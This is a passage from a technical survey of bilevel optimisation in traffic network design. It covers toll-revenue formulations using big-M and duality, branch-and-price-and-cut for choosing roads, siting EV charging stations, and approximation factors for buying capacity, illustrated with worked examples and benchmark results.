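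If $M$ is too small, the solver can return a wrong answer with nothing in the output to reveal the mistake. Suppose the two-road example has a third road from A to B that always takes three hours. Nobody uses it, because road 2 takes at most two. The best toll on road 1 is still one hour and the trip costs 1.5 hours, so the third road has an excess cost of 1.5 hours. If the modeller sets $M = 1.25$, the solver must keep the cost of the trip at 1.75 hours or more, and it returns a toll of 1.5 hours and a revenue of 0.375 as optimal. With $M = 1$, it returns a best possible revenue of zero.

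There is no quick general test for such errors. For linear bilevel problems, Kleinert, Labbe and colleagues (2020), in *There's no free lunch*, proved that checking whether a given $M$ preserves the followers' optimal responses is as hard as solving the original problem. They also concluded that no efficient general method could compute a correct $M$, but *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP* (2023) disputes that conclusion. A fast algorithm can compute correct values, but they are too large to be practical.

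For tolls, the structure of the road network limits the flows and labels, and these limits give a value of $M$ that is certain to be large enough. Beck and colleagues show that no traffic goes round in circles when every road has a positive cost, so a pair never puts more than its own demand on a road. No road therefore carries more than the total demand of all pairs. Each label is then at most the cost of the lowest-cost route when every road carries that total demand and charges its highest toll.

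$M$ may also be much larger than necessary, which slows the solver. The solver first relaxes the problem by letting $z$ take fractional values. With a toll cap of two hours, road 1 of the example can never cost more than three hours, so $M = 3$ is safe. If $z_1 = 0.6$, road 1 may carry 0.6 of the traffic and still have an excess cost of $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ hours. At a toll of two hours, road 1 costs 2.6 hours and road 2 costs 1.4, which just satisfies the constraint. This gives a first bound of 1.2 on the revenue, although the true maximum is 0.5. With $M = 30$ the first bound would be 1.875. The solver has to close the gap between the bound and the true maximum by branching.

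Beck and colleagues add inequalities that remove pointless alternatives. A pair never uses a road in both directions, so at most one of the two $z$ variables can be 1. Setting the toll on an unused road to its maximum changes nothing, so the solver need not compare the lower tolls at which the road would also stay empty.

### Using duality instead

Anjos and Neto published a formulation in October 2026 that has no yes-or-no variables and no $M$. It relies on the Beckmann potential. For fixed tolls, minimising the potential is a convex problem, and it has a dual, a maximisation problem whose value never exceeds the potential of any feasible traffic pattern. With affine delays, the dual chooses a price $\ell_e$ for each road and a cost $\lambda_w$ for each pair:

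$$\max\ \sum_w d_w \lambda_w - \sum_e \frac{(\ell_e - a_e - \tau_e)^2}{2 b_e} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_w \le \sum_{e \in r} \ell_e \ \text{ for every route } r \text{ of pair } w .$$

(If a road's delay is constant, so that $b_e = 0$, the fraction disappears and $\ell_e$ may be at most $a_e + \tau_e$.) Strong duality holds, which means that the highest dual value equals the lowest potential. Three requirements can therefore replace $x \in W(\tau)$:

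1. The traffic pattern is feasible.
2. The prices and costs satisfy the dual's constraints.
3. The potential is no larger than the dual value.

A pattern that meets all three requirements minimises the potential, so it is an equilibrium. The third has the same purpose as the value-function cuts used in siting problems.

At equilibrium the best dual prices are simply the road costs, $\ell_e = a_e + b_e x_e + \tau_e$. Substituting them turns the fraction into $\tfrac12 b_e x_e^2$, which combines with the same term in the potential. If $R$ stands for revenue, what remains is

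$$R + \sum_e x_e (a_e + b_e x_e) \ \le\ \sum_w d_w \lambda_w, \qquad \lambda_w \le \sum_{e \in r} (a_e + b_e x_e + \tau_e), \qquad R = \sum_e \tau_e x_e ,$$

together with the feasibility of the traffic. The left side of the first inequality is what drivers actually pay, in tolls and time. The right side is at most what they would pay if everyone were on a cheapest route at current costs. Drivers cannot pay less than that, so the two sides must be equal and everyone must be on a cheapest route.

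At a toll of one hour in the two-road example, half the traffic is on each road. Revenue is 0.5 and total travel time is 1, which add up to 1.5. Each route costs 1.5 hours, so the inequality holds. If the solver put all traffic on road 1 at this toll, the total cost to drivers would be 2, but $\lambda$ could be at most 1, the cost of the empty road 2, so the inequality would fail.

The linear conditions for enforcing a fixed target pattern contained the same comparison, but there the traffic was a known constant, so toll times traffic was linear. Here both are unknown, which makes $R = \sum_e \tau_e x_e$ the only nonconvex constraint. The first inequality is convex quadratic, because $b_e x_e^2$ curves upwards, and the route inequalities are linear. In the congestion-free problem that Bui and colleagues study, each pair takes a single path, so it either uses a toll road or does not, and a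 modeller can turn the product into linear constraints. This no longer works with congestion, because a pair can split its traffic in any proportion.

A city network has far too many routes to write out all the route inequalities, so Anjos and Neto add them as needed:

1. For each pair, find a cheapest route at the equilibrium with no tolls and another at the equilibrium with every toll at its cap. Include only the inequalities for these routes.
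2. Solve the problem.
3. Run a shortest-path search at the resulting road costs. If some pair has a route cheaper than its $\lambda_w$, add the inequality for that route and return to step 2.
4. If no pair has one, stop. The tolls are optimal.

Step 4 is justified because leaving out inequalities cannot lower the maximum revenue, so every round gives an upper bound. If a round's solution satisfies all the inequalities, its revenue equals that bound and the solution is optimal.

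The bounds from this formulation can be very good. In the two-road example, the convex constraints alone give

$$R \le (1 + x_2) - x_1^2 - x_2(1 + x_2) = 2 x_1 x_2 \le 0.5 ,$$

which is the true maximum, so the solver has nothing to split.

### Why toll caps affect solving time

The product matters when different drivers would tolerate different tolls. Suppose two groups of one unit each can cross a bridge that takes no time. The first group's free detour takes two hours and the second group's takes one. The bridge can earn at most 2, either from both groups at a toll of one hour or from the first group alone at a toll of two. If the solver ignores the equation for revenue, it can set the toll to two hours, send everyone over the bridge, and count 2 from the first group and 1 from the second. An operator could earn this total of 3 by charging each group a different toll.

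Solvers do not ignore the product altogether. They replace it with the tightest linear inequalities that hold for every toll from zero to the cap and every amount of traffic from zero to its maximum. With at most two units of traffic on the bridge, the inequality that matters is

$$R \ \ge\ \bar\tau x + 2\tau - 2\bar\tau .$$

With a cap of two hours, the first bound on revenue is 2, which is exact. The bound rises to 2.67 with a cap of four hours and 2.89 with a cap of ten. The solver then divides the range of tolls and adds tighter inequalities for each part, so a wider range takes more work. A higher cap also requires a larger $M$ in the formulation of Beck and colleagues, whose objective contains the same products.

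Even without a legal cap on tolls, a planner can derive one if every origin-destination pair has a toll-free route. In the two-road example, road 2 takes two hours even if everybody uses it, so no driver's travel time and toll ever add up to more than two hours. A toll above two hours leaves road 1 empty and raises no revenue, and so does a toll of exactly two hours. The planner therefore loses nothing by capping the toll at two hours.

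Anjos and Neto prove the general version. For each origin-destination pair, compute the cost of the cheapest toll-free route when its roads are as full as the demand could make them, and let $\Lambda$ be the largest of these costs. Then some optimal plan has $\tau_e \le \max(0, \Lambda - a_e)$ on every toll road. On the bridge, this caps the toll at two hours, the value at which the bound was exact.

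The potential also gives a bound on revenue without any search. Let $V(\tau)$ be the lowest value of the potential at tolls $\tau$. Raising tolls never lowers it. At an equilibrium the potential consists of the revenue and an untolled part, and the untolled part is at least $V(0)$. Hence

$$R + V(0) \le V(\tau) \le V(\bar\tau), \quad \text{so} \quad R \le V(\bar\tau) - V(0).$$

In the two-road example, a toll of two hours moves everyone to road 2, which gives a potential of 1.5. Without a toll the potential is 0.5, so revenue is at most the difference, 1. The crude bound, the highest toll times the most traffic, is 2, and the true maximum revenue is 0.5.

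The bound of 1 is also the area under the graph of traffic against toll, a straight line that falls from 1 at no toll to 0 at a toll of two hours. Revenue is the area of a rectangle under that line, and the largest such rectangle has half the area under the line, so the best revenue is 0.5. Lowering the cap on the toll brings the bound and the best revenue closer. If the law limits the toll to 0.4 hours, the bound is 0.36 and the best revenue is 0.32.

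### Working route by route

Anjos and Neto's third approach applies Wardrop's condition to whole routes, so each route has either $h_r = 0$ or $c_r = \lambda_w$. Modern solvers accept the constraint that at most one of $h_r$ and $c_r - \lambda_w$ is nonzero, and branch on it directly, without $M$. The modeller again starts with a few routes and adds lower-cost ones as a shortest-path search finds them.

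This time, though, adding a route gives traffic another option as well as adding an inequality. The search stops when no missing route is cheaper than the ones in use. The plan is then a true equilibrium, but it may not be the best one, because traffic on a missing route might have raised more revenue.

The two-road example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the search starts with only road 2, the route in use at a toll of two hours. All traffic then takes road 2, and revenue is zero whatever the toll. If the solver leaves the toll at two hours, road 1's travel time plus toll is two hours, the same as road 2's, so the search stops with zero revenue. Including road 1 from the start avoids this.

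The same thing happened on larger networks, to a lesser extent. When Anjos and Neto started the search with only the routes used at the highest tolls, it missed the optimum on 11 of 53 test problems whose best revenue they knew, falling up to 11.2 per cent short. When they also included the routes used at zero tolls, it found the optimum on all 53.

### Results on test networks

Sioux Falls, a simplified network of the city in South Dakota, has been a standard test case since 1975. Beck and colleagues gave the solver an hour for each problem. On the full network, it proved a revenue optimal only for the smallest of four problems, which had five origin-destination pairs and four toll roads. With ten pairs and eight toll roads, the optimality gap after an hour was 302 per cent. With the bottleneck objective, which contains no products of toll and traffic, it solved each of the four problems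 in about four minutes or less.

Anjos and Neto compared all the formulations on the same laptop processor, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per problem. They used a 12-junction part of Sioux Falls, the full Sioux Falls network and a network of Eastern Massachusetts, with two to ten toll roads. In every formulation with separate traffic variables for each origin-destination pair, they merged pairs that share a destination, which makes the problem smaller without changing its optimum. Following Beck and colleagues, they halved the delays on toll roads to make those roads attractive. They capped each toll at the road's original travel time when empty.

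| | Part of Sioux Falls | Full Sioux Falls | Eastern Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions and roads | 12 and 36 | 24 and 76 | 74 and 258 |
| Test problems | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Yes-or-no variables and $M$: proved optimal | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no variables and $M$: no feasible plan found | 8 | 31 | 45 |
| Duality: proved optimal | 52 | 35 | 26 |
| Duality: no feasible plan found | 0 | 0 | 0 |
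| Route by route: matched the best known plan | 55 | 52 | 59 |

The formulation with $M$ often found good tolls, but its bounds were too weak to prove they were good. On the small network, when it ran out of time after finding a plan, the median gap between the plan and its own bound was 21.3 per cent. Better bounds from the other methods showed that all of these plans were within 0.9 per cent of the optimum.

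The duality formulation left larger gaps on the bigger networks. The full Sioux Falls network had 19 problems that neither exact method solved. On these, the formulation's median gap was 2.2 per cent and its largest was 13.2 per cent. Eastern Massachusetts had 34 such problems, with a median gap of 2.1 per cent and a largest of 42 per cent.

A planner cannot tell from the number of origin-destination pairs whether an exact method will finish. The duality formulation solved the five Sioux Falls problems with all 528 pairs in 149 to 1,355 seconds, but ran out of time on two of the five with only four pairs. On the small network, the search on one problem with eight pairs and ten toll roads went through more than 3.7 million parts without proving that it had found the best tolls.

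Toll caps had a clearer effect. Anjos and Neto reran the 55 problems on the small network with three different caps. The typical time below is a geometric mean that counts unfinished runs as 1,800 seconds.

| Cap on each toll | Solved with $M$ | Solved with duality | Typical time with duality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the road's empty travel time | 41 | 55 | 5 seconds |
| The road's empty travel time | 33 | 52 | 25 seconds |
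| Only the cap implied by toll-free routes | 8 | 23 | 404 seconds |

Tighter caps make the problem easier but reduce the operator's revenue. On the 23 problems that a solver finished at all three cap levels, revenue was a median of 2.34 times as high under the loosest caps as under the tightest. With no legal cap, 31 problems remained unsolved by either exact method. The formulation with $M$ found a plan for 21 of these, and its plans were better than those from duality, with an average gap of about 20 per cent compared with 38 per cent. An operator free of regulation would do well to run both methods.

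The solver was usually much faster when it searched route by route, taking 20.5 seconds in total for all 55 problems on the small network. On all three networks, its plans came within 0.2 per cent of the optimum wherever an exact method had established it. But Anjos and Neto tested this search only with the caps set at the roads' empty travel times, so its performance on uncapped problems, which are the hardest for the exact methods, remains unknown.

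### What depends on affine delays

Beck and colleagues state their formulation for any positive, continuous delay functions, including ones that differ between pairs or depend on traffic on other roads, but their explicit formula for $M$ and all their experiments assume affine delays. With curved delays, the constraints on excess cost are no longer linear, and a solver has to approximate them as well.

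The duality formulation relies on the assumption more heavily. It needs the delay on each road to depend only on the traffic there, so that a potential exists. If the delays are also convex, as in the Bureau of Public Roads form, the inequality between what drivers pay and what they could pay remains convex. But each route inequality now requires $\lambda_w$ to be no larger than a convex function, which generally does not define a convex set, so there would be many sources of difficulty instead of one.

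Replacing curved delays with affine ones changes the problem considerably. In the tests, the travel time on a road with traffic $x$ and capacity $u$ is its travel time when empty multiplied by $1 + 1.5\,x/u$, instead of the usual $1 + 0.15\,(x/u)^4$. Beck and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 to keep congestion visible. In many of their solutions, the busiest road is typically at about 35 per cent of capacity. At that level, the affine formula adds 52.5 per cent to the travel time and the usual one adds about 0.2 per cent. The two formulas add the same delay only when traffic is a little over twice the capacity. The experiments therefore show how fast the methods work, but not which tolls would earn the most in Sioux Falls.

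Two of the bounds hold even when delays are not affine. The toll caps hold whenever delays never fall as traffic grows, with the travel time on an empty road replacing $a_e$. The bound $V(\bar\tau) - V(0)$ holds whenever there is a Beckmann potential, and a planner can compute it from two equilibria. In the earlier example with one road that always takes an hour and another that takes $x^4$ hours, no driver pays a toll of more than one hour on the second road. The potential is 1 with a one-hour toll and 0.2 without a toll, so revenue cannot exceed 0.8. The best toll is 0.8 hours, which earns about 0.535.

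## Choosing sites or roads with proof of optimality

A planner must decide whether to build each candidate road or site. Twenty candidates allow more than a million plans, each with its own equilibrium. Exact methods avoid computing most of these equilibria by proving that no plan in a whole group beats the best plan found so far. The number of groups still grows exponentially in the worst case, since the problem is NP-hard, but this number is often manageable on test networks.

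Let $z_e = 1$ if the planner builds candidate road $e$ and $z_e = 0$ if not. If road $e$ costs $g_e$ to build and the budget is $G$, the planner solves

$$\min_{z,\,x}\ \sum_e x_e t_e(x_e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e g_e z_e \le G, \quad z_e \in \{0,1\}, \quad x \in W(z),$$

where an unbuilt road carries no traffic.

### A bound from drivers who follow orders

Dropping the condition $x \in W(z)$ gives the high-point relaxation, in which the planner chooses the traffic as well as the roads. Every feasible solution of the original problem remains feasible, so the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on the objective value of any plan.

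Suppose road 1 of the two-road example exists and road 2 is a candidate. Any toll must be the same on both roads, so the planner cannot use prices to move drivers from one to the other. In the high-point relaxation, the planner builds road 2 and sends a quarter of the traffic over it, which gives a total travel time of 0.875. Drivers who choose their own routes would all stay on road 1, so the true total is 1 with or without the new road.

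The branch-and-bound search used for revenue tolls can also use this bound. Each group contains plans that are the same for some candidate roads and differ on the rest. The solver splits a group by choosing an undecided road and separating the plans that include it from those that don't. It bounds each group by solving the relaxation, in which undecided roads can be partly built. When a group has only one plan left, the solver computes that plan's equilibrium and records the true total.

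In most yes-or-no problems, a solver can close a group of plans as soon as the relaxation builds every road either fully or not at all, but Braess's paradox makes that unsafe here. In the Braess network from earlier, with 0.9 units of traffic and the free link as the only candidate, the relaxation builds the link, sends 0.1 units over it and gives a total travel time of 1.3. At equilibrium, however, everyone uses the link and the total is 1.62, compared with 1.305 without the link. The search finds the better plan only if it also examines the group without the link.

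### Cutting off traffic that drivers would not choose

The search above is already exact, but its bounds can be weak. A value-function cut tightens them by using the Beckmann potential, which is lowest at the equilibrium. In the two-road example, the relaxation's split of three quarters and one quarter has a potential of 0.5625. The lowest possible potential is 0.5, so the cut is

$$\tfrac12 x_1^2 + x_2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2 \le 0.5 .$$

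With $x_2 = 1 - x_1$, this becomes $(x_1 - 1)^2 \le 0$, so $x_1 = 1$. The bound rises from 0.875 to 1, which ends the search and proves that road 2 is not worth building.

A cut calculated for one plan must not exclude the drivers' true response to another. Opening a road never raises the lowest potential, because the old traffic pattern remains possible. (This holds even when the road makes every trip longer. In the Braess network with one unit of traffic, the link lowers the potential from 1.25 to 1 while the trip goes from 1.5 hours to 2.) Closing a road that nobody uses changes nothing either, but closing a used road can raise the lowest potential, so the cut has to loosen in that case. Rey and Levin (2024), in *A Branch-and-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for Discrete Network Design Problems*, write it as

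$$B(x) \ \le\ B(x^f) + M \sum_{e:\ x^f_e > 0} (1 - z_e),$$

where $x^f$ is the equilibrium for the plan that produced the cut and the sum runs over the candidate roads in use. For $M$ they take the lowest potential when the planner builds nothing, which is always large enough.

The loosening can weaken the bound. Suppose that road 2 exists and road 1 is the candidate. Without road 1, everyone takes road 2 and the potential is 1.5, so the cut is $B(x) \le 0.5 + 1.5\,(1 - z_1)$. If the relaxation builds 80 per cent of road 1, the cut limits the potential to 0.8, which again permits the split with a potential of 0.5625. The bound then returns to 0.875 and stays there until the search fixes $z_1 = 1$.

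### From LeBlanc to branch-and-price-and-cut

LeBlanc (1975), in *An Algorithm for the Discrete Network Design Problem*, was the first to use branch and bound to choose road improvements. To bound a group of plans, LeBlanc opened all the undecided roads regardless of budget and computed the system optimum. The bound is valid because an extra road never increases total travel time when drivers take assigned routes, but it is loose when the planner can afford only a few of the roads.

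Farvaresh and Sepehri (2013) kept the budget and the yes-or-no choices in the relaxation, which gave tighter bounds but required solving several integer programs for each group. They also found that an earlier method was wrong to derive its bounds from equilibrium traffic instead of the system optimum.

In *Global optimization methods for the discrete network design problem*, Wang, Meng and Yang (2013) studied how many lanes to add to existing roads and strengthened the relaxation with a constraint on the potential. Their problem needs no loosening term because adding lanes changes travel times but closes no roads, so the equilibrium traffic for one plan is still possible under any other.

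Rey and Levin made each bound easier to compute by replacing the total travel time on each road, a convex function of its traffic, with straight lines that touch it from below. In the two-road example, suppose the solver starts with the tangents at the untolled equilibrium, $2x_1 - 1$ for road 1 and $x_2$ for road 2, and treats negative times as zero. The relaxation then splits the traffic evenly and gives a bound of 0.5. Adding the tangents at that split raises the bound to 0.75 and puts three quarters of the traffic on road 1. Adding the tangents at this new split raises the bound to 0.875, the exact value. Farvaresh and Sepehri had used tangents to the total travel time over all roads. Separate tangents for each road give a tighter bound because the solver can combine tangents from different rounds.

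The other obstacle is the number of routes, which Rey and Levin handle by column generation. The solver starts with a few routes for each origin-destination pair and solves the linear program. The solution gives each road a price, the amount that one more unit of traffic on it would add to the total. A shortest-path search at these prices finds any missing route that would lower the total, and the solver adds it and solves the program again. The result is a valid lower bound only once no such route remains, since a missing route might have lowered it. This stopping rule is reliable because the program is linear, unlike in the route-by-route search for revenue tolls, which could stop at poor tolls. Operations researchers call the search for missing routes pricing, so the whole method is called branch-and-price-and-cut.

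Rey and Levin tested four methods on 180 problems, with a one-hour limit and a target gap of 1 per cent. The problems used Sioux Falls, Eastern Massachusetts and a network of central Berlin with 398 junctions. Each network had versions with 10 and 20 candidate roads and three budget levels. The table gives the share of problems solved and the time by which each method had solved half of them.

| Method | Solved within an hour | Half of all problems | Half of the Berlin problems |
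|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-price-and-cut | 86.7% | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The same without column generation | 80.3% | 591 seconds | 2,545 seconds |
| LeBlanc's method | 71.1% | 1,383 seconds | 2,096 seconds |
| Farvaresh and Sepehri's method | 48.3% | not reached | not reached |

LeBlanc's method performed better than one might expect for its age because it needs only equilibria and system optima, which modern algorithms compute quickly. Farvaresh and Sepehri's tighter bounds took so long to compute on the larger networks that their method solved only 11.7 per cent of the Berlin problems.

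The best version of the new method used no value-function cuts. Rey and Levin compared the method with and without these cuts on six problems. The cuts reduced the number of groups examined in five of the problems but lengthened every run. For one Sioux Falls problem with 20 candidates, they reduced the number of groups from 19,057 to 11,127 but increased the running time from 1,835 to 3,367 seconds because each linear program was larger.

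The first bound is probably weak mostly because the relaxation allows partly built roads. It limits traffic on a candidate road to $z_e$ times the demand of the whole network, so building 5 per cent of a road, for 5 per cent of the cost, lets it carry 5 per cent of all trips at full speed. On the same six problems, the first bound was between 6 and 20 per cent below the best plan.

### Charging stations and battery range

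The charging-station method of Nankali and Levin, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, uses the same kind of search. The planner chooses sites $l$ within a budget to solve

$$\max\ p \sum_l v_l - q \sum_w \big(D_w - d_w(z)\big).$$

Here $v_l$ is the number of cars that charge at site $l$, $p$ is a fixed price, $D_w$ is the number of people who want to make trip $w$, and $q$ is the penalty for each trip that cannot be made. The number of trips made, $d_w(z)$, is $D_w$ if the stations allow at least one route within battery range, and zero otherwise.

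A driver's cost has three parts: travel time, waiting time that grows with the number of cars at a station, and a charging cost that depends on how empty the battery is on arrival. The charging cost includes both the price per minute and the value of the driver's time. Each part fits into a Beckmann potential, so the equilibrium can still be found by solving a convex problem.

The battery limit would normally make the shortest-path search much harder, because a route is usable only if the car never runs flat. Nankali and Levin avoid this by copying each junction once for every battery level at which a car could arrive. A road links a copy of one junction to a lower-charge copy of the next, but only if the car has enough charge to drive it. A charging station adds a link from each of its low-battery copies to its full-battery copy. Every path in this larger network is feasible, so an ordinary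 shortest-path algorithm works for computing equilibria and for finding missing routes in column generation.

The high-point relaxation now puts drivers at whichever stations earn the most. Suppose cars with a range of 100 kilometres make a 150-kilometre trip, with stations at kilometres 30 and 110. Every car must stop at both and pays $p$ twice. If the planner adds a station at kilometre 75, one stop is enough and requires less charging, so drivers use only the new station and revenue halves. The relaxation would instead send every car to all three stations and count three payments per car. A value-function cut would remove that outcome. The example contradicts Nankali and Levin's remark that more stations always increase revenue and reduce unmet demand.

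Their cuts take the same form as those for roads, with a loosening term for closed stations, but that term is not enough in this model. Unlike a new road, a new station can raise the lowest potential, because it may allow trips that nobody could make before. Suppose stations A and B each make one trip possible, and each trip adds one hour to the potential. With only A open, the potential is one hour. The cut calculated for that plan also limits the potential to one hour when both stations are open, although the true value is two. The solver would therefore underestimate the revenue from building both and might discard the best plan.

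A modeller can repair the cut by adding an artificial road for people who stay at home, with a fixed cost higher than any trip. Total demand is then constant, and opening a station only gives people more choice. No published test shows that the flaw did any harm. The search computes the equilibrium for each finished plan, so the revenue calculated for the chosen plan does not depend on the cuts, but the proof that no other plan is better depends on them.

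The largest test on each network gave these results:

| Network | Junctions | Junctions with battery levels | Candidate sites | Time | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Massachusetts | 74 | 1,624 | 30 | 236 seconds | 0.00% |
| Anaheim | 416 | 4,015 | 40 | 3,169 seconds | 0.00% |
| Barcelona | 1,020 | 7,559 | 40 | 10,531 seconds | 0.91% |

The first version of the paper also claimed gaps below 1 per cent on every problem, but its tables showed gaps of 1.6 per cent for Anaheim and 3.8 per cent for Barcelona with 40 candidates, after about an hour. The revised runs used a faster laptop and had more time. Solving the linear programs, which grow with every route the solver adds, took about nine tenths of the Barcelona run.

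The budget affects both the solution time and which stations are chosen. In Eastern Massachusetts with 30 candidate sites, the solver took 168 seconds and chose 9 stations when the budget was 30 per cent of the cost of all sites. At 40 per cent it took 52 seconds and chose 12 stations, enough to serve every trip that could be served. Larger budgets added no more stations.

Nankali and Levin compared their method with two genetic algorithms, which keep a population of plans, combine pairs of them and make random changes. One was simple, and the other had a larger population and more ways to escape a poor plan. Both used the same driver model as the exact method to compute equilibria. The exact method found equal or better plans in every test and took between a third and a fiftieth of the time. Some of the time difference arises because a genetic algorithm has no bound, so it keeps running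 after finding its best plan. The genetic algorithms' plans were sometimes very close, with one only 0.07 per cent short of the reference, but establishing this required the exact method.

With 40 candidate sites in Barcelona, both genetic algorithms chose 15 stations and the exact method chose 13. Nankali and Levin call the two extra stations over-building, but their objective does not include construction cost, which only has to stay within the budget, so a plan with spare stations can score just as well. A planner who wants the cheapest of the tied plans has to add construction cost to the objective.

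### What "exact" means

An exact method returns a plan and a proof that no other plan in the model is better by more than a stated gap. A gap of 1 per cent can be more than half the gain from doubling the budget. For one set of ten candidate roads in Berlin, raising the budget from 25 to 50 per cent of the cost of building them all reduced total travel time by 1.8 per cent.

The proof also relies on accurate equilibria. Rey and Levin stop each equilibrium calculation at a tolerance of 0.001. In the two-road example, an equilibrium gap of 0.001 allows about 2.2 per cent of the drivers to be on road 2, where none should be. The computed total is then 0.979 instead of 1, and this 2.1 per cent error is twice the optimality gap that the search is meant to guarantee. Recomputing the equilibrium of the final plan with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would reduce the error to less than 0.1 per cent, but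 it would not recover a rival plan that the search had rejected because of a similar error. Value-function cuts are less sensitive, since the potential of an approximate equilibrium is slightly too high, which makes the cut a little looser but still valid.

These calculations do not test the assumptions about drivers. The charging model assumes that people who need to charge will pay any price and wait any length of time. When Nankali and Levin varied station capacity in Eastern Massachusetts, the average wait ranged from 1.4 to 24.7 minutes, but the best six stations and the amount they earned stayed the same. Real drivers facing a 25-minute wait might charge at home or take the train, and the best sites could then be different. The price is also the same at every station, so the planner cannot use it to draw drivers away from a crowded one, as a planner who chose both prices and sites could.

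The tests also assume that every car starts with a full battery and charges to full at every stop, and they lengthen the roads so that many trips exceed the range. The results therefore suit long-distance corridors better than city driving. The same network can represent cars that start partly charged, but the planner would have to solve the problem again, and the earlier proof of optimality would not apply to the new solution.

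## Fast methods with a guaranteed worst case

An exact search can run for hours and still leave a gap. For one of the planner's problems, how much road capacity to buy, some methods need little more than a round of shortest-path searches and always find a plan that costs at most a fixed multiple of the best one, called the approximation factor. With a factor of 1.25, the plan costs at most 25 per cent more than the best one on any network.

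The problem is the one Gairing and colleagues proved hard. The planner starts with no capacity and buys all of it at a price per unit, to minimise total travel time plus building cost.

### The relaxed problem

Suppose a road takes $a + b\,v/z$ hours when it carries traffic $v$ and has capacity $z$, and each unit of capacity costs $l$, converted into hours. If drivers followed instructions, the planner would choose $z$ to minimise

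$$v\left(a + b\,\frac{v}{z}\right) + l z .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $z = v\sqrt{b/l}$. Congestion and construction then cost $v\sqrt{bl}$ each, so every unit of traffic costs

$$a + 2\sqrt{bl} ,$$

however much traffic there is. The reason is that a planner who doubles the capacity whenever traffic doubles keeps the delay the same. Each road therefore has a fixed price per driver, and the best plan sends every origin-destination pair along its cheapest route at these prices. One shortest-path search per pair is enough.

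Patrice Marcotte found this reduction in 1986, and Gairing and colleagues extended it to a wider class of delay functions. If the delay is $S(u)$, where $u = v/z$ is traffic per unit of capacity, the best $u$ solves $u^2 S'(u) = l$ and the price per driver is $S(u) + u S'(u)$.

Let road 1 of the two-road example take $x_1/z_1$ hours and road 2 take $1 + x_2/z_2$, with capacity priced at one hour per unit on both. The prices per driver are 2 on road 1 and 3 on road 2, so the planner buys one unit of capacity on road 1 and none on road 2. Travel time and building cost are one hour each, for a total of 2. Road 2 is infinitely slow without capacity, so all drivers take road 1, as planned.

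This makes an exact solution easy to find when all drivers share a destination or all share an origin, because the cheapest routes then form a tree.

When a network has several origins and destinations, a road that the planner builds for one group may be a shortcut for another. Suppose one unit of traffic travels from C to D on a village road, which takes $v/z$ hours and whose capacity costs one hour per unit. Another unit travels from A to B. It can use a bypass, which takes 1.6 hours and costs almost nothing to build, or cut through the village. Local streets link A to C and D to B. They take no time, and the planner has to build them anyway for other traffic.

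The village road has a price of 2 per driver, so the relaxed plan sends the A-B traffic over the bypass and buys one unit of capacity in the village, at a total cost of 3.6. But the village road then takes only one hour, so A-B drivers cut through the village until it takes 1.6 hours. Total travel time is then 3.2 hours, and the total cost rises to 4.2.

Marginal-cost tolls of $u S'(u)$ on every road would solve this problem completely. The revenue would also exactly cover the cost of building the roads, because $v \cdot u S'(u) = l z$. In the example, the toll on the village road, the revenue from it and the cost of building the road are all one hour. The methods below are for planners who cannot charge tolls.

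### Marcotte's method

Marcotte's method replaces the toll with delay, lowering each road's capacity until the delay alone equals the relaxed price. The relaxed routes are then the quickest, so the relaxed traffic pattern is an equilibrium and the planner does not have to compute one.

With affine delays, the method halves the capacity $z$ on every road. This doubles the congestion term from $\sqrt{bl}$ to $2\sqrt{bl}$, so the delay rises to $a + 2\sqrt{bl}$. The construction cost per driver falls to $\tfrac12\sqrt{bl}$, so the total is $a + 2.5\sqrt{bl}$ instead of $a + 2\sqrt{bl}$. The ratio of these totals is largest when $a = 0$, where it is 5/4. No plan can cost less than the relaxed one, so the method's approximation factor is 5/4.

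In the village example, halving the capacity makes the village road take two hours, and the A-B drivers stay on the bypass. The total is $2 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 4.1$. The best plan buys 0.625 units, the most it can buy without making the village road quicker than the bypass, for a total of 3.825.

The method can also raise the cost of a plan that drivers would already follow. In the two-road example, the relaxed plan was already an equilibrium with a cost of 2, but halving the capacity of road 1 raises the cost to 2.5, the full 25 per cent. A planner should therefore first check whether drivers would follow the relaxed plan unchanged.

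### The link to the price of anarchy

For other delay functions, the factor depends on a number $\mu$. Draw the delay $S$ as a curve, and a box under the point $(x, S(x))$ with one corner at the origin. Then fit a rectangle into the part of the box above the curve, with its top left corner in the top left corner of the box. The number $\mu$ is the largest share of the box that such a rectangle can fill:

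$$\mu = \max_{S,\ x,\ 0 \le \gamma \le 1}\ \gamma\left(1 - \frac{S(\gamma x)}{S(x)}\right),$$

where $S$ ranges over all the delay functions that may occur. For affine delays the largest share is $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ at $\gamma = \tfrac12$, which gives $\mu = \tfrac14$. This is the same quarter that appeared in the proof that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. In general the price of anarchy is $1/(1-\mu)$.

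Marcotte's method has the factor $1 + \mu$. If it lowers a road's capacity to a fraction $\gamma$ of the relaxed amount, total travel time on that road becomes equal to the road's entire relaxed cost, and the remaining construction cost comes on top. As a share of the relaxed cost, that remainder is

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{u S'(u)}{S(u) + u S'(u)} ,$$

which is the area of one of the rectangles, so it is at most $\mu$. Marcotte had proved the factor for delays that are a single power of traffic, and Gairing and colleagues proved it in this general form.

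A planner who builds the relaxed capacities and lets drivers choose their own routes gets a factor of $1/(1-\mu)$, which is always worse than $1+\mu$. For affine delays, the two factors are 4/3 and 5/4. For delays that grow to infinity at a finite capacity, the price of anarchy is unbounded, but $1+\mu$ never exceeds 2.

### Scaling every capacity by the same factor

Gairing and colleagues also proposed a different method. It multiplies all relaxed capacities by a single number $k$ and computes the equilibrium that results.

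Let $C$ be the cost of the relaxed plan and $p$ the share of it that is travel time. After scaling, construction costs $k(1-p)C$. Let $T$ be the total travel time at the new equilibrium. By the variational inequality, $T$ is at most what the relaxed traffic pattern would take at the new delays. On each road, the part of this that exceeds the old travel time is again a rectangle above the delay curve, and it is at most $\mu/k$ of that road's share of $T$. Hence

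$$T \le pC + \frac{\mu}{k}\,T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le \frac{pC}{1 - \mu/k} .$$

Adding the construction cost and choosing the best $k$ gives

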